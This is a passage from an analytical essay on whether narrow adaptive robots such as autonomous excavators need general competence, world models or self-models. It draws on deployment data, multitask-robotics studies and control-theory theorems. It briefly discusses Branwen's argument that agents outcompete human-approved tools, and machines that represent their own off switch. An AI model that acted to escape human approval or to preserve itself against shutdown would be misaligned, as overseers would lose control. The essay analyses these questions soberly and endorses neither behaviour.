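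Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialists perform better, so the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. They appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds roughly that no learning method beats every other across all possible problems, so a method that does well on some must do worse on others. They add that a network trained on several tasks can suffer from negative transfer, in which the tasks compete for its capacity and its performance on them drops.

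The theorem gives weak support for this conclusion. It covers every problem that could be written down, including ones where soil behaves arbitrarily, while tasks on a building site share the same gravity, hydraulics and dirt. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure. Trenching and grading have much in common, so experiments are needed to determine whether a broadly trained policy digs better than a specialist.

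Their own proposal calls for systems that can learn any useful task quickly, and it would judge a system by how fast it acquires new skills. A trenching machine that never learned anything else would score badly, however well it dug. For high-stakes work, though, they favour strong specialists that engineers combine into larger systems, which is close to Eric Drexler's proposal to divide work among separate AI services.

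### What single-task machines achieve

Driverless haul trucks provide the largest body of evidence. *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026*, a report by the research firm GlobalData, counts 5,684 on surface mines in July 2026. The July 2024 edition counted 2,080, and the 2025 edition, carried by GlobeNewswire, counted 3,832.

| July | World | China | Everywhere else |
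|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,080 | 562 | 1,518 |
| 2025 | 3,832 | 2,090 | 1,742 |
| 2026 | 5,684 | 3,843 | 1,841 |

The last column comes from subtraction. Almost all the growth was in China. Elsewhere the fleet grew by about 15% in the first year and 6% in the second. GlobalData does not make the trucks, so its counts are more independent than the manufacturers', but they include trucks that are only "autonomous-ready" and may still have drivers. The counts also don't measure how well the trucks work. Mining Technology reports that about 4.2% of trucks, drills and underground loaders combined are autonomous or autonomous-ready.

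The available output figures come from the companies. Canadian Mining Journal's *Mining giant Komatsu reaches 1,000th autonomous haul truck* reports that trucks using Komatsu's system have moved more than 11.5 billion tonnes since 2008. According to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes*, 78 converted trucks at the Roy Hill iron ore mine in Western Australia have moved over 500 million tonnes. The first 100 million tonnes took more than three years, and the latest 100 million took five months. If all 78 trucks ran throughout those five months, each moved roughly 8,400 tonnes a day. The fleet was growing over this period, so the faster pace does not show that the trucks drove any better.

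Mining companies typically claim that autonomous equipment raises productivity by 10 to 30%, according to Mining Technology. Some of this gain presumably comes from trucks not stopping for meals and shift changes, rather than from skill. Even a 10% gain would make the trucks useful, and they are narrow machines that only haul. A machine can therefore be useful without general intelligence.

A haul truck follows set routes on roads that people grade and water, so it may be useful only because it has little to adapt to. An excavator is a better test of whether a narrow adaptive robot can be useful, because its work keeps changing the ground in front of it.

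Bedrock Robotics announced in August 2026 that its excavators were digging with nobody in the cab at customers' sites, including a water treatment plant in Nevada and a large earthmoving project in Texas. The company says it trained its system on tens of thousands of hours of field work, then tested it for a year under human supervision. A site manager sets the initial plan, and the machine perceives its surroundings, plans its motion and digs. Bedrock's announcement doesn't include figures for how much the machines dig in an hour, how this compares with a human operator, or how often they go wrong. Obando (2026) covered the launch in a trade press article, *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites*, and attributes the account of the technology to the company. Gravis Robotics' claim about changing ground is about handling a range of conditions rather than a range of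 tasks.

Published studies measure performance better than other reports do, but over fewer scoops. Zhao and colleagues' small excavator and Grütter and colleagues' rock-lifting policy both came fairly close to human performance, and neither system can do anything outside its job. Together, these results make it likely that a narrow machine can handle unknown ground well enough to be useful, though neither trial lasted long enough to include much wear, bad weather or buried rubbish.

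Makers of humanoid robots sell them as general machines, but factory customers use them for one operation. The American company Figure reported in 2025 that its Figure 02 robots had worked at a BMW plant for eleven months. By the company's own count, they ran for about 1,250 hours and loaded some 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding, which is about 26 hours a week and one part every 50 seconds. A purpose-built machine could also do this job, but a humanoid has the advantage that the factory doesn't have to rebuild the workstation around it.

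Speed is still a problem for humanoid robots. At the Chinese parts maker ZhaoFeng, humanoids called Kuavo reportedly take 35 to 40 seconds to handle a part that a person handles in about 15. At the middle of that range, a robot would need twenty hours to match an eight-hour human shift. Using the robot could still be profitable if it is cheap and reliable, but this is not evidence that a general-purpose body improves performance on a narrow job.

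### Who handles the exceptions

All these machines depend on people for anything outside their job. Level A.4 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale of autonomy covers agents that perform every task on their own in certain circumstances and leave the rest to human oversight. They place Waymo there because it may ask for human help in unusual cases. Haul trucks and Bedrock's excavators seem to belong at the same level.

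Bedrock says its excavator stops if a person or an unauthorised object comes too close, and waits until the area is clear. Stopping is a sound response to almost anything unexpected, and it requires no understanding of what has happened. But if the object is a fallen fence panel, the excavator can't solve the problem, and work is delayed until a person with general competence moves the panel.

EACON's *Autonomous Retrofitted HD1500 Fleet Begins Day-Shift Autonomous Operations in Western Australia* (2026) shows how much human work even a small autonomous fleet involves. EACON, which converts existing trucks, began running six without safety drivers at a gold mine in July, so far only on the day shift. Staff first had to prepare the site's infrastructure and check the system's features against local conditions, and the company says live production requires more on-site support, from operations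 to training. Evans (2026) reports in *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce* that mines with such fleets are redefining roles and retraining workers.

The number of people needed depends on how often the machines need help. If each of 78 trucks needs help once every four hours, and each problem takes a person five minutes to solve, the fleet generates about 98 minutes of work an hour, which two people could handle. If each truck needs help every twenty minutes, the same fleet requires about twenty people, and replacing the drivers saves much less. These rates are invented, and neither Bedrock nor EACON gives a real one in its announcement. The real rate would be a better measure of how far narrow competence goes than the tonnage is.

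The trucks show that a machine need not be general to do this work, though a defender of general intelligence could correctly argue that they succeed only because people in the control room and the pit still supply it. A work site as a whole may still need general competence somewhere. No deployment described here contradicts that, and an owner who wanted no people on the site would have a reason to put some of that competence into the machines.

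### Generalists against specialists

The case for generality also rests on experiments in which robots trained on many tasks did better at individual tasks. In *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), a large group of laboratories pooled more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot, trained one network on them, and compared it with the methods that individual laboratories had developed for their own robots. Where a laboratory had little data, the shared network's average success rate was about 50% higher. Where a laboratory had plenty, a small shared network did worse than a specialist, but a much larger one did better. This fits Goldfeder and colleagues' account of tasks competing for capacity, and suggests that engineers can sometimes solve the problem by using a larger network.

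The study is now mainly of historical interest, and its comparisons were loose because the laboratories' methods differed in many ways besides their data. Toyota Research Institute ran a stricter test in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). The institute trained a network on nearly 1,700 hours of robot recordings, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on particular tasks. It compared this network with others of the same design that were trained from the start on a single task. It ran about 1,800 blind trials in random order on real robots, and more than 47,000 trials in simulation.

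The fine-tuned networks generally beat the specialists and were more robust when conditions differed from those in training. They also needed only a fifth to a third as much data to learn a new task. Without fine-tuning, the broad network did not consistently beat the specialists. Broad training helped mostly as preparation for specialising, so the results partly support both sides.

Google DeepMind's more recent *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) reports how quickly a broad model can learn to control new robots. The model was tested on two robots that were included only in the final stage of its training. With a few hours of data, it reached success rates of 53.3% on one and 75.6% on the other, compared with 6.7% and 33.3% for its predecessor. The comparison shows that broad models are getting better at specialising, but not that they beat specialists, because it includes no network trained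 on those robots alone. Even the higher success rate, with failures in about a quarter of attempts, is too low for work on a building site.

All this work involved arms handling objects, mostly on tables. An equivalent test for excavators would be to train one policy on trenching, grading, loading and rock lifting, fine-tune it for trenching, and compare it with a policy trained only on trenching. The tabletop results suggest that the broad policy would do better where trenching data are scarce. But engineers can already simulate years of digging, which removes part of this advantage.

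These experiments also don't establish how general the finished machine is. Networks tend to lose old skills when they train on new ones, which Kriuk lists as an unsolved problem. A policy that learned forty tasks before engineers fine-tuned it for trenching may afterwards be good only at trenching. If so, general training helped produce the machine, but the machine does not need to stay general to do its work.

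### Branwen's argument that agents outcompete tools

One economic argument is that bounded systems will lose out even if they work. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen responded to a proposal to keep AI safe by building only tools, which give people information and leave them to act on it. Branwen argued that agents, which act on their own, would outcompete tools for two reasons.

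People are slow, so wherever speed and labour costs matter, a system that has to wait for a person's approval will lose to one that doesn't, and someone will offer a version that doesn't need approval. If an excavator takes twenty seconds a scoop and a supervisor takes another ten to approve each one, the machine's output falls by a third.

The other argument concerns intelligence. A system that can choose actions can also choose what to learn from. It can pick the most informative examples, run experiments, decide how to use its computing time, and adjust how it trains. Branwen concludes that an agent will become better than a tool even at prediction, the tool's intended speciality. An excavator that makes a test scoop when it is unsure of the ground is running a small experiment, and it learns something that a system limited to watching an operator would have to wait to see.

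The argument about speed has held up well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that large companies have accelerated their work on AI agents since 2023, and cite Salesforce's aim of deploying a billion of them by the end of 2025. In heavy work the question is almost settled, because a driverless truck acts on its own, which makes it an agent in Branwen's sense.

But a driverless truck is also narrow. Branwen's argument is about whether a system acts directly or through a person, and much less about how many jobs it can do. An owner who no longer has a supervisor oversee every scoop gets a faster trenching machine, but it still only digs trenches. The argument extends to general machines only if competition also rewards machines that take over planning and the handling of exceptions.

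That premise has some support. Bedrock says it is moving towards fleets that "self-orchestrate entire scopes of work", with dump trucks, bulldozers and loaders working alongside the excavators. This would shift some of the site manager's work into software. But the incentive to automate planning is weaker than the incentive to automate digging, because a manager sets a plan once and the machine then makes hundreds of scoops. If the manager plans the evening before, the machine loses no time. A wrong plan is also expensive, so a customer may be willing to pay for a person to check it. The incentive to add competence is stronger for handling exceptions, because each one stops a machine until someone gets to it.

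### How Gemini Robotics 2 divides the work

Google DeepMind's latest robot system is an example of more general competence. The company's 2025 report *Gemini Robotics* introduced an action model that controlled robots directly. By September, Google DeepMind (2025) was describing a pair of models, a planner and an action model. It had built both on its general Gemini models and fine-tuned each for its role.

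*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the version released in July 2026. The planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, talks to people, monitors the room, works out the steps, and tracks progress until the task is finished. The action model, Gemini Robotics 2, can control a humanoid's whole body, whereas earlier versions controlled only the upper body. When asked to put a watering can in a green bin on the bottom shelf, the humanoid Apollo 2 walks to the table, picks up the can, carries it a few steps to the shelves and puts it in the bin. Parada concedes that the robots still need to move faster. A smaller action model, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, runs on the robot itself and usually needs fewer than 200 examples to adapt to a new two-armed body.

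Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, explain that the planner can hand movement over to any action model. Developers list the robot's abilities as tools, such as an action model or a navigation program, and the planner calls them as needed. It can also call Google Search or any other function they supply. In one demonstration, the planner used the existing controls of Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, to make it fetch a snack.

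For the trench, a developer could supply a function called "dig" that runs a small policy trained only for digging. The planner would receive the instruction "dig from this stake to that one, two metres deep", call the function, check the result and call it again if necessary. The digging policy would have almost all the skill with soil but would not need to be general, because almost all the generality would be in the planner.

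The trench may not need such a planner either, because a depth sensor can measure it to within a few centimetres, so the robot does not have to judge its progress by eye. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 judges how far a task has progressed, on a five-level scale, with 57.4% accuracy. That is better than the other models they tested and well above the 20% expected from guessing if the levels were equally common. General visual judgement is more valuable where no instrument measures success, as in their example of a rubbish bag that the robot has to tie properly.

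*Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind's model card for the planner, forbids using it in safety-critical work, where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. That clearly includes digging near people with a twelve-tonne excavator. Parada calls the release a milestone towards artificial general intelligence in the physical world and says that robotics has to move past single-task automation to reach its potential, but the planner currently may not be used for the heaviest single-task work.

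### When a one-task robot contains a general model

Suppose a manufacturer puts a general planner in an excavator and sells it for digging trenches, and the machine does nothing else. It is narrow if the word describes its job, but not if the word describes its competence.

A person who digs a trench for an afternoon is doing a narrow job but can still do many other things. The same is true of this excavator's planner, ER 2. Google DeepMind built it on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general model, and trained it on that model's data as well as on material about robots. If "narrow" means competent at only a small family of tasks, the excavator contains a component that isn't narrow.

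A simple way to tell narrow competence from general competence is to change the instruction without changing the weights. An excavator with one of the small digging policies cannot take a new instruction, because its inputs are joint positions, forces and a few measurements of the ground. An engineer would have to retrain it before it could do another job. For the excavator with the planner, the bucket limits what it can do to the ground but not what it can plan. Given a new instruction, it might plan a ramp, write to the site manager or search the web, if it had the tools.

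Action models fall in between. The On-Device 2 model accepts instructions in ordinary language, but it outputs only numbers that move the robot, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that its ability to generalise to tasks unlike those in its training is limited. It may contain much general knowledge from its underlying language model, but it can use that knowledge only to move the robot. Calling such a machine narrow would exaggerate slightly, though much less than calling the planner narrow.

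What a robot can do depends as much on its tools as on its model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same model can have a very different profile depending on its environment and the tools it can use. An excavator's planner that can call only "dig", "move" and "stop" can do little outside the trench. If a routine software update adds web search and a messaging account, the excavator looks and digs the same, but it can now affect much more than the trench. Removing unneeded skills from the model itself would be a more lasting fix than restricting its tools, if engineers can do it reliably.

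A buyer therefore learns little about how general a machine is from watching it work. Two excavators could dig identical trenches at the same speed, even if one runs a model with 77,000 weights that encode only bucket movements and the other runs a model that can also discuss contract law. To tell them apart, the buyer would have to ask what model each machine runs, which instructions it accepts, and what other systems it can call.

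## What an adaptive robot must know about the world and itself

A buyer can't tell what model an excavator runs by watching it dig, but some theorems conclude from good performance alone that a machine contains a model of its surroundings. If these theorems apply to digging, an excavator that copes with unknown ground has a world model, whether or not its engineers built one in. They would also give some support to the claim that useful adaptation requires a self-model, since the excavator's own arm is part of what it has to control.

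A world model is information inside a system that someone could use to predict the results of possible actions. The estimate *b̂* in the earlier worked example meets this definition, although it is a single number, because we can multiply it by any effort to predict how much soil a pass will remove. The depth rule contains no such information. The controller that keeps no estimate and adds each shortfall to its effort is harder to classify. Once it has settled at an effort of 2 and a cut of 1 decimetre, an engineer can divide the cut by the effort and find that *b* is 0.5. The machine contains this information but doesn't use it to predict anything, so it needs several passes to reach a new target. Much of the disagreement about the theorems is about whether information like this counts as a model.

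### The regulator theorems

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who studied control in machines and animals (cybernetics), published a theorem in a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." A regulator is anything that keeps an outcome steady, as a thermostat does with temperature.

Conant and Ashby's proof establishes much less than the title of their paper. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *General agents contain world models* that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each situation in one fixed way. Conant and Ashby interpreted this fixed set of responses as the model. But the response can be the same in every situation, so an excavator that always pulled with full force would count as a model of the soil if full force were the best choice in every soil.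 Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) add in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the proof covers only good regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex".

In 1976, Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published a more exact result from control engineering, the internal model principle. According to this principle, a controller can cancel a class of disturbances perfectly, and keep doing so when the machine differs slightly from its design, only if it contains a copy of the process that generates those disturbances.

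The depth rule illustrates this. Suppose a leaking seal lets the bucket sink by 0.05 metres a second. With a gain of 0.5 and a target of 2 metres, the bucket comes to rest at 2.1 metres, where the rule's command of 0.5 × (2 − 2.1) = −0.05 offsets the leak. The trench is then ten centimetres too deep. Engineers fix this by adding a term that accumulates the error over time. The bucket can then rest only at 2 metres, because anywhere else the accumulated error would keep changing the command. Once the bucket settles, the accumulator holds the correction that the leak requires. The leak is a process that holds one value, and so is the accumulator. In this sense, the controller contains a copy of the leak. If the excavator stood on a barge that rocked every six seconds, the controller would need a component that oscillates with the same period.

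This requirement is small, because the controller has to copy the disturbance but needs no model of the ground or the machine. Ruffini (2025) points out in *The Algorithmic Regulator* that the classical principle covers only linear systems, in which doubling the input doubles the response. For nonlinear systems, engineers need further assumptions to get similar results, and no complete equivalent exists. Hydraulics with a dead zone are nonlinear, and so is soil that holds firm and then breaks.

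Ruffini offers a theorem that doesn't depend on linearity. It considers the shortest program that reproduces the record of outcomes, and measures how much shorter that program is with the regulator switched on than with it switched off. If the regulator shortens the program by 20 bits, any explanation in which the regulator and the world share only 10 bits of information becomes about a thousand times less probable, up to a constant that the theorem leaves open. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program in general, so an engineer would have to estimate it. Sharing information is also a weak sense of "model". The accumulator shares information with the leak, but it can't predict what would happen if the operator swapped the bucket for a wider one.

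### Models that an observer ascribes

Virgo and colleagues prove that every good regulator has a model, but they change what "having a model" means. Their proof starts from a set of acceptable situations, such as all those in which the trench is within five centimetres of its planned depth. A situation includes both the machine's internal state and the state of the ground. The machine is a good regulator if there is a group of acceptable situations that it never leaves once inside. An observer can then interpret each internal state as a belief that the ground is in one of the states paired with that internal state in the group. Virgo and colleagues show that these beliefs always change consistently as the machine acts and takes readings, much as a careful reasoner's would.

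The theorem needs few assumptions. Baltieri, Capucci and colleagues (2025) had proved a related result in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, but only for controllers that observe everything they control, which no digging machine does.

This breadth means that the model may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has one internal state and therefore one belief, roughly that the door is somewhere it ought to be. This belief never changes. Their example at the other extreme is a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. They also stress that the observer decides what to treat as the agent, what it is trying to do and how it does it, so the model depends on the observer as much as on the machine.

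This makes it true but nearly uninformative to say that every good regulator has a model. It is more useful to ask how much the ascribed belief changes with the machine's state. An observer could ascribe to the adaptive controller a belief about hardness that improves from pass to pass. The boulder policy of Grütter and colleagues retains little beyond its latest readings, so any belief about the soil that an observer ascribes to it lasts a fraction of a second.

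Some people go further and argue that a machine must be conscious because good regulation requires a model. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) criticises this argument. It grants that a thermostat has a model of room temperature in the relevant sense, but replies that nobody takes the thermostat to be conscious. Given the gaps in Conant and Ashby's proof, it didn't have to grant that the thermostat has a model, but the reply works either way.

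### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues prove a much stronger result about a much more capable agent, which receives a goal along with its observations and is competent at every goal up to some depth *n*. A goal's depth is the number of steps the agent has to complete in order, so "reach the stake, then fill the bucket, then empty it" has a depth of three. Competence means that the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, where δ is its failure rate.

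Write *P* for the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. These transition probabilities are a complete description of how the environment responds to the agent. The theorem says that anyone who can query the agent with goals can recover an estimate of each *P*, with an error of at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound works out as follows:

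| Depth of goals, *n* | Largest possible error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 11 | 0.24 |
| 101 | 0.07 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 |

The bound in the first row is uninformative, because no estimate of a probability of 0.5 can be wrong by more than 0.5. At a depth of 101, the bound is tight enough to be useful. Greater depth can also make up for poor performance. At a depth of 101, an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent still encodes the probability to within 0.22.

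In the proof, an agent must choose between two goals. Suppose each scoop at a certain spot fills the bucket with probability 0.7. The agent has to make ten scoops there, and its first move commits it either to filling the bucket at most *k* times or to filling it more than *k* times. When *k* is 6, "more than six" is the better choice, with a 65% chance of success. When *k* is 7, "at most seven" is better, at 62%. A competent agent's choice therefore changes between *k* = 6 and *k* = 7, from which an observer can infer that the probability is about 0.7. The agent may contain no table of probabilities, but it needs equivalent information to choose well. Richens and colleagues conclude that any agent trained to be general must learn a world model.

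They tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agent failed completely at some goals, so it did not meet the theorem's assumption about competence. The average error of the recovered model still fell as the agent learned to handle deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem predicts. This suggests that the result can hold even when its assumptions are not fully met, although a building site is far more complex than an environment with 20 states.

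The bound is weaker for rare events. If the bucket has a 1% chance of hitting a pipe, then at a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1 the error can be as large as 0.015. That is more than the probability itself, so an agent could meet the standard and still treat hitting the pipe as impossible. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) adds that a policy alone doesn't determine every transition. Outside the theorem's conditions, a model can differ from the real environment and still make the same policy look competent.

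Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, where the very next state has to be the right one, its behaviour puts no limit on what any transition probability could be, even if the agent is optimal. Its behaviour may show that one movement is likelier to work than another, but the better movement could still work nearly always or hardly ever.

### Why the theorem does not reach a trench digger

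An excavator that only digs trenches doesn't meet several of the theorem's assumptions, most importantly that the agent can take many different goals. The proof needs only a small set of either-or goals like the one about the ten scoops, but a small digging policy can't take even those, because it accepts no instructions, such as to choose between filling the bucket at most six times and filling it more often.

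Digging is also irreversible. The theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, but no sequence of bucket movements turns a trench back into undisturbed clay. It also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same chances of success, which stops being true as the bucket's teeth wear down. An engineer could restore this assumption by counting wear as part of the state. But the theorem requires the agent to observe the whole state, and an excavator can't directly observe its own wear or the soil below the surface.

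Some of these conditions can be dropped. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and act partly at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. Cifuentes acknowledges that the extension is odd in one respect, because its goals refer to the true state of the world and an agent can therefore achieve one without detecting it. If the goals refer instead to what the agent observes, the agent can be optimal without any knowledge of the world behind its observations. An excavator has this kind of goal if it judges its trench by its own depth sensor.

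The theorem about immediate outcomes applies fairly well to the depth rule, which depends only on the present error. It doesn't apply to a policy trained to lift a rock at the end of a long stroke, because early movements matter there for what they make possible later. A trained digging policy may contain a world model, but neither theorem can show that it does or that it doesn't need one.

### What a single task demands

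*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) comes closest to the case of a one-task machine. It calculates how much a policy that is optimal for a single reward reveals about its environment to someone who knew nothing beforehand. This amount is the number of states multiplied by the logarithm of the number of actions. An excavator that distinguished 100 situations and chose among four movements would carry 100 × log₂ 4 = 200 bits of information about its environment.

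A robot that can make four movements in each of 100 situations has 4¹⁰⁰ possible policies. Relabeling the movements in an environment makes a different policy the best one, so each policy is best in an equal share of all possible environments. Learning which policy is best therefore narrows the possible environments by a factor of 4¹⁰⁰, which is 200 bits of information.

Those 200 bits are very little compared with a full model of the environment, which would require 39,600 separate probabilities. Each of the 400 combinations of situation and movement has 99 independent probabilities for which situation comes next. Writing down the policy takes the same 200 bits, so the theorem shows that none of them is wasted, but it doesn't reveal any knowledge beyond the policy. It also covers only exactly optimal policies in fully observed environments, and Harwood and colleagues make no claim about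 the form the information takes.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) drops the requirement of perfection and assumes only good average performance. It concludes that the only distinctions a machine must represent are those its tasks test. Memory is an example. Suppose a small rock has disappeared behind the bucket and is equally likely to be on the left or the right. Steering to the correct side catches it in 90% of attempts, and steering to the wrong side in 10%. A policy that remembers which side the rock was on can succeed 90% of the time. A policy without memory gets the same readings in both cases, so it can't match its steering to the rock's position and averages 50% whatever it does. Any policy that does clearly better must have an internal state that differs between the two cases.

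The boulder policy fits this account. It had almost no memory and often failed once the rock was out of sight, but it didn't need memory to adapt to the soil.

Nayebi also proves that a machine whose tasks mix several regimes needs a lasting variable that tracks the current regime, and compares such variables to functional primitives of emotion. In an excavator, the variable might record only that the ground has been hard lately. Calling that even a primitive emotion suggests far more than the mathematics supports.

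A theorem that Richens and Everitt published in 2024 is more of a challenge to the idea that a robust digger needs little knowledge, because it concerns the range of conditions an agent can handle rather than the range of tasks. As Richens and colleagues summarise it, an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, which captures what causes what as well as what tends to follow what. They conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. A machine that dug nearly perfectly in every soil would then have to encode how hardness, moisture and wear each affect the bucket.

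Real diggers fall short of that standard. Nayebi notes that the 2024 theorem concerns the agent's worst performance rather than its average, and the boulder policy was much less reliable in hard soil than in soft. As such machines improve, the theorem gives us reason to expect them to have more causal knowledge. That knowledge would be about soil, hydraulics and buckets, since those vary from site to site.

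### Grades of self-model

The term "self-model" can mean anything from knowing the length of an arm to being aware of death, so the claim that an adaptive robot needs one is hard to judge unless we specify how much self-knowledge the robot needs.

| Grade | Example on the excavator | Does the trench require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed body dimensions | The lengths of the boom, stick and bucket | Usually |
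| Learned body model | A network that predicts how the arm moves after a command | No, but it can save trials |
| Model of damage | A record that one cylinder has lost a third of its force | No |
| Model of its limits | The range of soils in which it digs reliably | Not for digging, but for stopping in time |
| Itself as something that can be switched off | A prediction that the trench stays unfinished if someone turns the key | No |

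Almost every automated excavator has the first grade. Its software needs the lengths of the arm's parts to calculate depth from the cylinder readings. If the bucket's teeth have worn down by four centimetres and nobody has updated the figures, the trench comes out up to four centimetres too shallow. Even this grade isn't strictly necessary, because a laser on the site could measure the trench directly and send the depth to the machine.

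A learned policy is a little harder to grade. Nobody has to give the network the length of the stick, but training adjusts its weights to one particular arm, and the policy would dig badly with another. The weights contain information about the body in much the same way that the controller that has settled at an effort of 2 contains the value of *b*.

*Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (Koos, Cully and Mouret, 2013) defines a self-model more strictly, as a predictive model of the whole body that is "accessible to introspection" and placed within a model of the environment. In practice, the model was a simulation of a six-legged robot on a flat floor that the robot's software could run whenever it needed a prediction.

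### Recovering from damage

A self-model should be most useful after a robot is damaged, because the robot's old policy fits a body it no longer has. Three experiments with walking robots addressed this problem using progressively fewer resources.

In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson presented a four-legged robot that worked out its own body plan. It had eight motorised joints, and its software started without a description of how the parts fitted together. The robot made a movement, and the software generated fifteen models of the body that might explain the resulting tilt. The software then searched for the movement for which the models' predictions differed most, since the result would rule out the most models, and the robot tried that next. After sixteen movements, the software used the best model to design a way of walking, and the robot carried it out.

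The method found the correct body plan in 13 of 30 runs. Two versions that chose their movements at random found it in 7 and 8 runs, so chance could explain the difference. The results after damage were clearer. When the robot lost the lower part of a leg, the software kept the body plan and re-estimated the limb lengths. Its average error for the damaged leg was 2.2 centimetres, compared with 4.6 and 5.6 for the random versions. The robot then found a new gait and moved forward again.

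Koos and colleagues objected that the software may spend time refining parts of the model that are irrelevant to walking, and that a gait that works in the model may still fail on the real robot. They also doubted that a robot should recheck its whole self-model each time something goes wrong, since the problem may be temporary.

Their own robot had six legs and used a simulation of its intact body that was never corrected for damage. The software looked for good gaits in the simulation and tried a few on the damaged robot, which measured its progress with an onboard depth camera. The software compared the predicted and actual results to estimate which other gaits would also go wrong. It then looked for gaits that were fast in the simulation and likely to work in reality. If a leg was missing, gaits that relied on it performed much worse than predicted, so the search moved away from them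 even though the robot had no record that the leg was missing.

The method took 25 tests on the robot and about 20 minutes. Koos and colleagues tried it when the robot had missing legs, a broken leg or failed motors, and report consistently better results than with Bongard's method or two kinds of ordinary trial and error. They designed the method and ran the comparison themselves, so we can be more confident that it did better than about how much better it did.

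Antoine Cully, Mouret and two colleagues reduced the time to less than two minutes in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015). They did most of the work before the damage, using a simulation of the intact robot to build a large map of different ways to walk, with a predicted speed for each. The damaged robot tried the most promising gait. If the result was poor, it lowered the predicted speeds of similar gaits and tried the next most promising one. It didn't diagnose the damage either.

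| Experiment | What the robot starts with | Does it identify the damage? | Cost of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bongard, Zykov and Lipson | A model learned from its own movements | Yes | 16 test movements, then a search in simulation |
| Koos and colleagues | A simulation of its intact body | No | 25 tests, about 20 minutes |
| Cully and colleagues | A map of gaits from a simulated intact body | No | Under two minutes |

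A robot therefore doesn't need a model of damage to recover from it. All three robots relied on some model of the body, but that isn't strictly necessary either. Koos and colleagues list earlier robots that recovered by trial and error on the real machine. A snake-like robot needed about 600 trials and ten hours, and a four-legged robot with a broken leg needed about 670 trials and two hours. A body model reduces the number of trials needed. If a scoop takes twenty seconds, an excavator would need more than three hours for 600 trial scoops and about eight minutes for 25. Bad trials also do far more harm with a twelve-tonne machine than with a small walking robot.

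These results only partly apply to excavators. A six-legged robot can lose a leg and still walk because the other legs can compensate. An excavator has only one arm, so if the boom cracks, no policy can make it dig the trench. Adaptation can help with partial faults, such as a weak cylinder or a worn pin, but ordinary feedback already handles many of these. For the rest, a mechanic would prefer a machine that can report which part is failing. A model of damage may therefore be more useful for maintaining the excavator than for controlling how it digs.

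In 2025 Yuhang Hu, Jiong Lin and Lipson continued the group's work on learned self-models with a robot that learns its own shape and how it moves from ordinary video of itself. The robot can use this self-model to plan movements and to detect and allow for a change in its body, such as a bent arm. This makes a learned body model easier to obtain, since nobody has to write the simulation by hand, but it doesn't show that a robot needs such a model.

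### Knowing when to stop

A viewpoint in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM argues that, for safety, each AI system should have an internal model of its scope, detect when it is leaving that scope, and warn its users or ask for help. People who see a program beat every human at Go tend to assume it is clever in other ways, and so they trust narrow systems with work outside their competence. The article dates from the years just after AlphaGo appeared and assumes that each system would automate only one narrowly defined task. More general models have since made that forecast outdated, but the case for warnings doesn't depend on it. The case may even be stronger now, because people are more likely to place too much trust in a machine that can hold a conversation than in one that can only dig.

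Such a model can be simple. An excavator could store the ranges of torques, slopes and bucket loads that occurred in training, and stop when a reading falls outside them. The network that Wagner and colleagues trained has a more refined model, which outputs an uncertainty estimate for each property of the soil. The robot that Koos and colleagues built had no model of its damage, but it had a small model of its limits because it estimated which gaits would work as expected. So a machine can have a higher grade of model without having every lower one.

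The warning system is hard to make accurate. Suppose that one scoop in a thousand is beyond the excavator's competence, and that the system catches almost all of these but gives a false alarm on 1% of the others. A thousand scoops take about five and a half hours and produce about one justified alarm and ten false ones. The excavator therefore stops about every half hour, and after a few days the site staff may begin to restart it without checking why it stopped. These rates are invented, but whenever real problems are rare, even a good detector will produce mostly false alarms. Missing a real problem is worse than a false alarm, and it can happen when conditions are unlike the machine's training, because the machine may fail to detect the difference and keep working.

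### Representing the off switch

A model of limits describes where the machine performs well. It needn't cover whether the machine will keep running, and even a fuel gauge doesn't add that. An excavator that stops and calls for fuel when its tank is 10% full compares the fuel level with a threshold, without predicting what would happen to its work if the engine died.

The last grade in the table requires a world model that includes the machine, its switch and the switch's effect on the job. Such a model is of no use for digging. The small digging policies have no input that indicates whether the machine is on or off, and by Nayebi's principle a machine doesn't have to represent a distinction that its tasks never test.

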